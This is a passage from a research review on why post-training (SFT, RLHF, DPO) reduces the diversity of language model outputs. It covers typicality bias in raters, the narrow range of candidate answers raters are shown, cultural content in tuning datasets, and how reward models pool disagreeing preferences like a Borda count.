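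*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a follow-up from Conjecture, repeated the random-number test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The peak at 97 was gone, and across four prompts the base model was not consistently more random than the tuned ones. Commenters pointed out that the test's first version used davinci for comparison, although OpenAI had built both tuned models from a different base model. They also noted that the test measured only how uncertain a model was about its next token, so it could miss repetition across whole stories. One commenter recalled an RLHF model whose stories all ended in a wedding party, and such a model could still be quite unpredictable from word to word.

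In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) trained models under controlled conditions and measured the variety of next-token predictions and of finished texts after each training stage. SFT and reward-based tuning affected these two kinds of variety differently. Researchers can therefore attribute the loss of diversity to different stages depending on which kind they measure.

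Comparing successive commercial releases cannot show which training stage reduces diversity. In *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) analysed 4,374 stories and found more mode collapse in each successive version of GPT-3, but OpenAI had changed several things between versions.

### RLHF compared with SFT

Kirk and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison. They used SFT on about 120,000 examples to teach LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. They then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and trained the SFT model further with RLHF at β = 0.05. When each model wrote 16 summaries of the same post, the RLHF model's summaries had lower n-gram and embedding diversity. RLHF must have caused this drop, because it was the only difference between the two models. Across summaries of 500 different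 posts, RLHF reduced diversity much less.

The researchers also used the reward model without reinforcement learning, drawing 16 summaries of each post from the SFT model and keeping the one with the highest score. On the n-gram and embedding measures, these summaries were at least as diverse across posts as ordinary SFT summaries. GPT-4 also rated them above the RLHF summaries, so weak selection probably doesn't explain their diversity. The small loss of diversity across posts seems to come from the reinforcement learning rather than from the reward model's choices alone. The differences between SFT and RLHF also appeared at several sizes of OPT, a second family of base models.

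Contradiction scores for the summaries did not show this loss of diversity, and the evidence is weaker beyond summarisation. No measure showed a difference on general instructions, possibly because the answers were long. Another possible reason is that the SFT model in that test had learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, an RLHF model. If those answers were already narrow, the SFT model would have been narrow too, and further RLHF would have had less diversity to remove.

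Kirk and colleagues also tested whether a heavier KL penalty would preserve diversity. They trained summarisation models with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1, and the larger values gave less per-prompt diversity and generally worse summaries. In theory, collapse should occur mainly when the penalty is weak, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. With a very large β, the optimal model is almost identical to the SFT model, and so about as diverse, but the trained models had probably not reached that optimum. The result suggests that adjusting β may not preserve diversity in practice, though it comes from one base model and one task.

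### SFT and DPO in tests of randomness

Kirk's summarisation study measured how RLHF changed diversity after SFT, but not how much diversity SFT had already removed from the base model. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base model Llama 3.1 with versions from each stage of the Tülu 3 recipe, which applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. It also tested Llama Instruct, Meta's own tuned version. Each model was tested at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

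Random-number tasks have a known ideal answer, so they avoid the problem of separating useful variety from mistakes. Each model in the study produced 1,500 random integers from 0 to 10. Every model, including the base models, chose 7 most often, but the tuned models chose it far more often. By a standard measure, the tuned models were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models. The SFT model was the least skewed of the tuned models. When asked for ten random numbers in a row, the base models most often gave lists with three repeats, as a true random process does, while the tuned models most often gave lists with none.

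West and Potts also had the models play rock paper scissors and hide and seek against a program that had access to their move probabilities and chose the best reply to their most likely move. A predictable player loses heavily to such an opponent. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. The first row is the expected score of a perfectly random player, who would be found in an average of one in seven rounds of hide and seek.

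| | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0 | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Base model | −22 | −15 | 34 | 51 |
| Tülu after SFT | −25 | −21 | −18 | 6 |
| Tülu after DPO | −35 | −34 | −50 | −30 |
| Tülu after reinforcement learning | −40 | −34 | −55 | −34 |
| Llama Instruct | −37 | −50 | −13 | −38 |

DPO caused a larger drop than SFT in rock paper scissors, but SFT caused the larger drop in hide and seek. The stage with the largest effect therefore depends on the task, even when the models and the opponent are the same. The final reinforcement learning stage caused a drop of at most about five points.

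Each model received prompts in its own format, which included special chat markers for the tuned models but not for the base models. The gap between base and SFT models therefore includes any effect of the format. The format does not affect the gap between SFT and DPO models, because both are Tülu models that use the same markers.

West and Potts also ran a small poetry contest with human judges. The base models' poems were the most original in every case, but the judges found the tuned models' poems more pleasant.

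The loss of variety can carry over into what people write. In *Does writing with language models reduce content diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2024) had people write with either a base model or InstructGPT, a feedback-tuned model. Skobelev and colleagues report that writing with InstructGPT made the essays' content less diverse. This comparison cannot separate the effects of SFT and preference tuning, because OpenAI trained InstructGPT on both human-written examples and human ratings.

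### Three training routes from one base model

Studies published by 2026 attributed the loss of diversity to different training stages. O'Mahony and colleagues attributed the loss in creative tasks to reward-based tuning. Dang, Baek and colleagues attributed diversity loss to SFT in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025). They found that as SFT made a model's first attempt at a problem more likely to be right, the chance that at least one of many attempts would be right fell rapidly. Later reinforcement learning did not restore that chance.

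Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, asked whether the training data could explain the disagreement. They used Olmo 3, a family of openly released models whose developers published the model after every stage. The 13 models they tested, all with 7 billion parameters, follow three routes from one base model:

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
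|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 2.3 million answers with written-out reasoning, from two teacher models | 200,000 pairs | Checkable tasks, no KL penalty |
| Instruct | 2.2 million answers without reasoning, from several sources | 260,000 pairs | Same method as Think |
| RL-Zero (six versions) | None | None | Applied directly to the base model |

A teacher model generates answers that serve as training examples for another model. The teachers for Think were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the sources for Instruct included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

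The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and contested topics. For the Think models, they measured only the final answers, not the reasoning. They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1. The lower temperature reduced the base model's embedding diversity by only 11% on average, so it cannot explain the large losses below. The table shows the change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

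| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models lost diversity at different stages of training but ended up about equally diverse. By the Vendi score, the base model's 16 answers to a prompt were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct answers, compared with about 1.8 for both finished models.

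#### The hidden starting point

The 38% loss in the Instruct row combines a 62-point fall and a 24-point recovery. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after its SFT, not from the base model. That Think model had only 38% of the base model's diversity left, and training on the broader Instruct data raised this to 62%. Nobody has measured how much diversity the Instruct data would have removed from the base model itself.

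The two routes differ in more than the number of teachers. The Instruct data leave out the reasoning and add examples of a model calling software functions, and the DPO pairs differ too. Karouzos and colleagues say that the stage at which diversity is lost varies together with the data, and the comparison can't show more than that.

They also suggest that DPO has a smaller effect on Think because SFT has already made the model's answers very similar, leaving little difference between preferred and rejected answers for DPO to learn from. On four tasks, all in mathematics or programming, DPO slightly or moderately increased diversity in one of the routes. The largest increase was 21 points, for Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning then reduced diversity on that task by 37 points.

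#### Reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO

The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, but most of them gained little in quality. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for the finished Instruct model and 93% for Think. In story writing they kept about 100% of the base model's diversity, but GPT-4.1 mini, the judge, chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time. It chose the Think and Instruct stories 97% of the time, though those models had lost 63% of the base model's diversity.

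After longer training on code, one RL-Zero model solved 67% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, on its first attempt, compared with 2% for the base model. Its answers as a whole were also slightly more diverse than the base model's. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks therefore does not always reduce overall diversity, although this result comes from a single model tested on the kind of task it was trained for.

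#### Contested topics

The loss was especially large on PRISM, a set of prompts that Karouzos and colleagues used to test whether models impose one perspective on contested topics. Both the Think and Instruct routes lost 78% of the base model's embedding diversity. In Think, SFT accounted for 75 percentage points of the loss and DPO for 3. In Instruct, SFT accounted for 65 and DPO for 11. Most of the loss on these prompts therefore occurred before preference tuning.

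Embedding scores cannot show whether any opinions disappeared, or which ones. The contradiction measure, applied to the same answers, gives a score above 1 when pairs of answers contradict each other more than they agree. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers had become similar in content and phrasing but still contradicted one another, and the researchers could not tell whether this reflected different points of view or inconsistency. Vocabulary became more varied. Think's length-adjusted n-gram score on PRISM rose from 0.24 to 0.74, so a count of distinct words would have suggested that post-training had increased diversity.

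Narrowing sometimes led to the wrong answer. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer with a misconception. For every model, taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than taking the first one, because the most frequent answer tended to be the misconception.

#### Switching off the reasoning

Think models, unlike Instruct models, write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning caused the low diversity, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, which made the Think models answer directly. On most tasks diversity hardly changed. On PRISM, for example, it rose from 0.091 to 0.102, still far below the base model's 0.408. Accuracy often dropped sharply, by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. The researchers concluded that the loss of diversity is in the trained model itself and that users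 cannot undo it by turning reasoning off.

They say that diversity did not recover on any task, but their detailed scores show an exception for summaries:

| Summarisation task | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| News (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

Without reasoning, the model regained almost all of the lost diversity on Reddit posts, but quality fell. GPT-4.1 mini rated Think's CNN/DailyMail summaries better than the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it. Some of the regained variety may therefore come from worse summaries. The general conclusion holds for contested topics and mathematics, but not for every task.

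#### What remains among correct answers

Some of the diversity was lost only because the models made fewer mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured diversity among all answers and among only the correct ones, then calculated how much of the total fall also appeared among correct answers. The share was 83% for instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, and between 57% and 64% for mathematics. For two sets of programming problems, it was 38% on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval.

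These shares are rough. The scores published for the finished models imply higher shares on several tasks, including over 60% for MBPP. The base model also solved very few HumanEval problems, which left few correct programs to compare. Still, removing errors clearly explains some, but not all, of the loss.

Losing variety among correct answers has practical drawbacks. Two models each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt, but one had twice as much variety among its correct answers. A majority vote over 16 attempts raised the more varied model's accuracy by 15 points and the other's by 7. Stories and contested questions have no answer key, so measuring variety among correct answers cannot separate useful from harmful losses of diversity there, where the distinction matters most.

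### How SFT narrows a model

SFT trains a model to match its examples, including how often each kind of answer appears. Suppose every example answer to the income question recommends a higher minimum wage. A model that imitates the examples perfectly will always recommend it, even without preference tuning. If half the examples come from a second teacher that always recommends job training, the model will learn to split its answers evenly between the two policies and will still never recommend any others.

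Training on examples from only a few sources therefore produces few kinds of answer, however many examples there are. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned models on AI-written text from different numbers of sources and found that more varied sources reduced the collapse and preserved more of the range of outputs. Skobelev and colleagues found, using human survey answers, that SFT can even add variety when the examples are varied enough. They conclude that SFT does not inherently cause collapse, and that whether it increases or reduces diversity depends on the model and the data.

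A loss of diversity that appears during SFT may still have begun with people's preferences, because many of the models whose answers are used for SFT are finished chatbots. OpenAI trained GPT-4, one of the sources for Instruct, with RLHF. If RLHF narrowed GPT-4's answers, a model that imitates them will inherit the narrowness during SFT, and a stage-by-stage comparison will count it as a loss from SFT. The same problem applies to text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate answers that human labellers had rated highly.

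#### Chat templates

SFT also introduces the chat template, a fixed set of markers that shows the model where the user's message ends and its reply begins. Because the same markers surround every example, the model can learn to associate them with one tone and one way of opening a reply. Each token depends on those before it, so a standard opening makes a standard continuation more likely. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (Yun et al., 2025), which found that chat templates reduce diversity.

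janus had seen something similar in 2022. text-davinci-002 produced fairly even random numbers when the prompt looked like a session in the programming language Python, and even did better than davinci. The trick worked much less well when janus put the same code inside a chat. The Conjecture follow-up found less support for the idea: its early attempts to rewrite such prompts as questions and answers did not produce mode collapse. Both tests were informal, and neither used the fixed markers of a modern template.

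Prompt format can reduce diversity even without training. When Lake and colleagues put a few example conversations in a base model's prompt, its answers became more alike. A fair test of SFT would therefore use the same format for the base and tuned models, or run the tuned model both with and without its template. Otherwise, the measured effect of training would include the effect of the prompt.

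### The losses that belong to preference tuning

The most reliable evidence about preference tuning comes from comparisons that start with a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model and add one stage. These comparisons show that RLHF reduces diversity. Kirk and colleagues found, in two families of models, that RLHF made summaries generated from the same prompt substantially less varied. The evidence that RLHF makes answers to different prompts more alike is weaker, because that effect was small. The summarisation study does not show that RLHF removed opposing claims.

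DPO also reduces diversity, but how much depends on the earlier training. In the Instruct route, it removed 23 of the 62 points that remained after SFT (37%). In the Think route, it removed 4 of 38 (about 10%). West and Potts's results support an independent effect, since DPO made the Tülu models more predictable in both games and at both sizes, after SFT had already done so.

Preference tuning may also reduce kinds of diversity that the usual measures miss. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that the openings and emotional arcs of stories became less varied even with training methods designed to preserve diversity. An early diagnosis was that training had amplified preferences hidden in the reward. If so, at least part of this loss occurs in the preference stage.

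In Olmo 3, the large losses of diversity before DPO occurred during SFT, although some may come from the preference tuning of the teacher models. The Olmo comparison also does not cover RLHF in its original form, because neither Think nor Instruct was trained against a reward model fitted to human ratings. The small share of diversity that DPO removed on contested topics therefore does not show how much RLHF would have removed. Separating the causes would require training several SFT models from the same base, some on human-written examples and others on AI-written ones, and then applying the same preference tuning to each.

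## What raters are shown and what they prefer

A model's loss of diversity can begin in the preference data, before developers fit a reward model to that data. Raters may favour familiar wording when two answers are equally good, and the answers they compare may all express much the same view.

### Typicality bias

Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and to judge easily read text as better and more truthful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people who rate language model answers behave the same way, preferring familiar wording among answers of equal merit. They call this preference typicality bias.

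Their measure of familiarity is the probability that a base model gives to an answer, which is high for common phrasings. For any one prompt, the team treats the reward as a sum:

$$r(y) = m(y) + \alpha \log p(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $m(y)$ is the true merit of answer $y$, $p(y)$ is the base model's probability for it, $\alpha$ is the strength of the typicality bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. If $\alpha$ is zero, raters reward only merit.

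Under the best possible RLHF model, each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. If the base model is the reference, substituting the sum above for the score gives

$$\pi^{*}(y) \;\propto\; p(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{m(y) + \alpha\log p(y)}{\beta}\right) = p(y)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{m(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

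The noise drops out because it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The last step uses $\exp(c \log p) = p^{c}$ to turn the bias into an extra power of the reference probability. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which shifts probability towards the answers that were already most likely.

Suppose three answers have equal merit and $\alpha = \beta$, so that $\gamma = 2$. Each probability is then squared and divided by the sum of the squares, 0.38.

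| Answer | Base probability | Squared | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.25 | 66% |
| B | 30% | 0.09 | 24% |
| C | 20% | 0.04 | 11% |

A temperature of 0.5 has the same effect on a single choice, but here the sharpening applies to whole answers rather than each token. A very small bias can cause it. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, answer A scores only 0.09 points more than answer C and wins about 52% of comparisons between them.

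A less typical answer can still be the more likely one if its merit is high enough. In this example, C would become as likely as A if its true merit were 0.18 points higher. The bias toward typical answers therefore matters most for requests such as jokes and stories, where many answers are about equally good.

In practice the reference is normally the SFT model, not the base model. The result is then the SFT model's probability multiplied by the base model's probability to the power $\alpha/\beta$, which doesn't simplify to a single power. Familiar answers still become more likely, but the outcome also depends on how SFT changed the model.

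### The HelpSteer test

To test whether $\alpha$ is positive in practice, the researchers used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other was rated more helpful roughly 59% of the time. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

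The team also used five base models to score 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. This check did not control for correctness. The preferences in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4, so an explanation based on human psychology does not obviously apply to them.

The estimates of $\alpha$ cannot be put directly into the formula for $\gamma$, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the HelpSteer test used the average per token. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the average corresponds to only 0.0057 on the total. That gives a $\gamma$ of about 1.06 at β = 0.1, compared with 6.7 if the estimate is used directly, and about 1.6 at β = 0.01. The HelpSteer test is therefore evidence that $\alpha$ is positive, but it is little help in estimating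 how much narrowing would follow.

Under the formula, a positive $\alpha$ should also favour short answers, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer. But preference-tuned models usually write longer ones.

### Familiarity or quality?

Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. One may be clearer or better organised, and a base model may assign it a higher probability for that reason. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) describes a common assumption in the field that text that is probable under a model of human writing should seem more human, so people should rate it more highly.

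*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) provides some support for this. In the study, 146 crowdworkers rated 100 sentences. Ratings generally rose with the probability a model gave to the sentence, but the most probable sentences received surprisingly low ratings. Raters who cared only about quality could therefore still produce a positive $\alpha$ over most of the probability range. The low ratings for the most probable sentences suggest that a constant $\alpha$ is too simple.

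Length may also explain part of the HelpSteer result. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that, of the answer features it examined, length was most strongly associated with people's choices, holding constant the prompt, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen. The reported HelpSteer regressions do not control for length, so if longer answers are also easier to predict per token, a preference for length would look like a preference for typical text.

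In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) gave 28 models the opening of a published story and compared the author's next sentence with each model's own continuation. The author's sentence was typically two to four times as hard for the model to predict. Models predict their own text more easily, but measures that correct for this also showed that the author's sentence was less predictable. Less predictable writing also received higher quality scores, though with diminishing returns.

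A fair test of typicality bias needs pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried to make such pairs from short stories by Zephyr, a tuned 7-billion-parameter model. Asking for an improbable story did not make the stories less predictable. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 did, but some stories stopped making sense. The researchers also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability.

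They then rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. However, three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable stories, so the preference may have been for stories that made sense. The test could not settle the question because there were few pairs and some were deliberately extreme.

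#### AI judges and reward models

Language models now supply many of the preferences used in training. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that AI judges favour text with low perplexity (text that a model can easily predict) more strongly than human raters do. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a weaker link between perplexity and a judge's preferences, with correlations of about -0.3 to -0.4. Perplexity did not explain the judge's bias towards English. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

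Nik Khah and Bahreini's main experiment tested whether post-training makes AI judges prefer predictable writing. They followed two model families, Zephyr and OLMo-2, from the base model through SFT and DPO. At each stage, the model judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. When asked which story was better, none of the tuned models shifted towards the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point in the central estimate, though the data are consistent with a shift of up to about five points for the pairs that differed most.

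The same models did become more predictable as writers. The table shows how surprising their stories were to the other family's base model.

| Change from base model's stories | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | −9.2% | −24.9% |
| After DPO | −7.0% | −24.0% |

Nearly all of the change came with SFT. If typicality bias in preference data were the main cause of predictable writing, DPO should have added to the drop. The DPO stories were more predictable than the SFT stories to each family's own final model, but not to an outside model, so DPO made the style more distinctive of that family. The test covered two small models and ten prompts, but the result fits the evidence from Olmo 3 that much of the narrowing happens before preference tuning.

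Reward models do not consistently favour familiar styles either. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) scored 4,800 answers with five reward models and measured how typical each answer was of each of ten language models. From each language model's typicality score, they subtracted the median for the others, which left a measure of that model's particular style. The correlations between this measure and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, and some were negative, so a reward model can penalise a familiar style as well as reward it. This is not a direct test of $\alpha$, because the subtraction removes most of what is typical of text in general.

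Raters tend to choose more probable text, and a mathematical argument shows how this tendency could narrow the range of a model's outputs. The tests so far don't show that familiarity itself causes those choices or accounts for most of the observed mode collapse.

### Views missing from the candidates

Even unbiased raters can only choose among the answers they see. *What's In My Human Feedback?* distinguishes between the preferences a dataset can measure and those its raters express. Suppose the "always wage" model writes four answers to the income question. A rater who favours lower taxes has to pick one of four arguments for a higher minimum wage, perhaps the shortest or the best written. The reward model will learn about length or style from that choice, but nothing about the rater's view on taxes.

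*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this problem arises. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The prompts were 60 everyday requests, such as travel recommendations and help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them in a local language and chose among four answers to each. The researchers curated three of the answers so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. The fourth was a default answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

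The main analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. A choice at the secular or self-expression end scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a choice at the traditional or survival end 0. The researchers averaged each person's scores on each dimension, excluding choices of the default answer.

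In all five countries, participants' average scores clustered around the balanced position but spread widely in every direction. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o compared each response with the balanced answer. In English, the models' average scores fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expression quarter of the chart. Only 41% of participants were in the models' range, which the researchers defined as at or above the lowest model score on each dimension. The models leaned less towards secular and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

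The comparison probably overstates how much more varied people are than models. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, so each person's averages are based on only a few choices and would vary by chance even if everyone had the same values. The models' scores are averages over all the relevant prompts. However, chance does not explain why people were near the balanced position on average while the models were not.

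#### Why sampling more answers does not help

Developers usually obtain candidate answers by sampling one model several times or several models. Each draw is independent, so a view that a model rarely expresses will seldom appear in a small set. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, only 15% of its four-answer sets will contain one. Across the models, the researchers also found that an average of 15% of sets contained an answer expressing traditional values, while 30% contained one expressing survival values. Raising the temperature did not reliably increase these shares, because more random wording does not necessarily express different values.

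The researchers instead made the candidates differ by asking one model to write four responses together that represented diverse values, without naming any particular values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It resembles verbalized sampling, which prompts a model for several answers with their probabilities. Negatively correlated sampling raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

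To see whether this affected training, the team used prompts from PRISM, whose conversations and preferences come from 1,500 people. They compared three sets of candidate answers:

- independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B
- PRISM's original answers, sampled independently from 21 models
- answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together so that they would differ.

For each of the four values, GPT-4o chose the candidate that expressed it best. The researchers then trained two Llama models on these choices with SFT, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning. When the candidates were sampled independently, the trained models expressed the target value better than the originals about half the time, roughly what chance would give. That rose to about 70% to 90% when the candidates were made to differ. Asking one model for varied candidates was more useful than sampling 21 models separately.

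The result is strong evidence that the choice of candidates limits what models can learn from preference tuning. It does not show that people preferred the new models, because GPT-4o both chose the training preferences and judged the results. On a hand-labelled test set, GPT-4o was right about 86% of the time on the traditional-secular dimension and 78% on the other.

#### The Community Alignment dataset

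The team used the same approach to collect preferences from people. Their public dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators from the five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four candidate responses came from a prompt that asked for varied answers, and the fourth was a default Llama response.

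At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how people disagree about the same answers before any training method pools their judgements. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons, which can help distinguish a preference for an answer's values from a preference for its style. The wider range of answers still depends on what a model writes when asked for diversity, and it may miss views that the model does not know or portrays badly.

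### Cultural content in tuning datasets

The prompts in a dataset matter as well as the answers, because raters reveal little about their cultural preferences if none of the prompts concern culture. Cohere Labs' *The Culture Funnel* (August 2026) summarises an analysis of 5.6 million samples from public datasets. In the full paper, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) count a sample as cultural if it involves topics such as local knowledge, social norms, values, stereotypes, food or holidays. They used Cohere's language model Command A to tag the samples.

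| Dataset | Type | Tagged as cultural |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Text for training base models | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | SFT | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya | SFT, written by a multilingual community | 68% |
| PRISM | Preferences from a varied group of people | 50% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with AI | 24% |

The preference dataset, UltraFeedback, has a larger cultural share than the SFT dataset, Dolci, although Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline through the training stages. The mix of subjects explains the difference, since mathematics makes up 42% of the tagged Dolci samples and only 4% of UltraFeedback. Within the humanities and arts, the cultural share falls at each stage, from 88% in CulturaX to 49% in Dolci, 36% in UltraFeedback and 26% in OpenThoughts.

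The large drop after CulturaX is hard to interpret because Command A tagged whole documents in CulturaX but only users' prompts in the tuning datasets, and a long document is more likely to mention a place or custom. ShareLM is a fairer comparison because there too the model tagged only what users wrote. UltraFeedback's 18% is not far below the 24% in ShareLM's real conversations.

The tags are uncertain. The researchers compared them with the majority judgment of three people, using a score on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Scores for cultural tags ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi, and the score in English was 0.27. The people did not agree well with one another either, scoring between 0.24 and 0.57. Agreement about geographical location was much higher in most languages.

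A cultural tag also does not show whose perspective a text takes. India was the most often tagged location in both CulturaX and Dolci, but a prompt about an Indian festival could come from a participant or a tourist. The analysis did not examine the answers in the tuning datasets, so it cannot show which views those answers favoured.

Sahu's team also tested whether more cultural data would help. They took a small multilingual model that had already been through SFT and trained it further on only the culturally tagged part of an SFT dataset. Its accuracy on NormAd, a test of social norms in different cultures, rose by just 0.2 percentage points, and its accuracy in mathematics fell by 5 points. In a separate experiment, they trained the base model on the whole dataset with labels added for culture, location and subject. Compared with training on the same data unlabelled, the labels raised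 accuracy on NormAd by 8 points but lowered accuracy on a test of everyday cultural knowledge by 1 point. Increasing the share of cultural prompts may therefore do little by itself.

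## How one reward score represents people who disagree

A reward model gives each answer one score, even when the people who rated it disagree. Suppose raters split 60 to 40 between two answers. The Bradley-Terry formula fits that split with a score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The split might come from two groups with firm and opposite views, or from people who are all unsure and each pick the first answer 60% of the time. If the dataset doesn't record who made each choice, both cases produce the same data and the same gap.

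*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or instructions. In HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on the whole dataset, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52% of cases, and the model trained on harmlessness did so in 4%. The model trained on the whole dataset did so in 25%, although raters had not been instructed to balance the two goals.

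### Pooling as a Borda count

When there are only two answers, the one that most raters prefer gets the higher score, but with three or more, the majority's favorite may not score highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that training on pooled preferences ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up each option's share of the vote against every other option.

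Suppose 55% of raters rank a higher minimum wage (M) first, tax credits for low-paid workers (C) second and lower taxes (L) last. The other 45% rank C first, L second and M last. The table shows the share of raters who prefer the answer in each row to the one in each column.

| | M | C | L | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| C | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
| L | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

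C wins, although a majority prefers M to each alternative. Voting theorists call an option like M a Condorcet winner. The Borda count can fail to select such an option, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure among the known problems that carry over to reward models.

The reason lies in how training fits the scores. At the best fit, the scores satisfy this equation for every answer $a$:

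$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $a$, computed from the raters' choices. The left-hand side is the reward model's prediction of that total, and it is larger for answers with higher reward scores. Ranking the answers by reward score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. In the example, the fitted reward scores put C 0.53 points above M and M 0.99 points above L. The model predicts that 63% of raters prefer C to M, when only 45% do, and that 82% prefer C to L, when all of them do. No three scores can reproduce all the percentages in the table, so the fit matches only the totals.

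A reward model therefore does not always favour the majority's first choice. C wins because nobody ranks it last. The same rule lowers the scores of answers that divide people. In one of the team's simulations, the 20% of answers with the highest average value were worth twice that average to half of the raters and nothing to the other half. Raters agreed on the value of every other answer. An answer worth 0.7 to everyone would win 80% of its comparisons. An answer worth 1.8 to half of the raters and 0 to the others would win only 50%, despite its higher average value of 0.9. The fitted scores closely followed these win rates.

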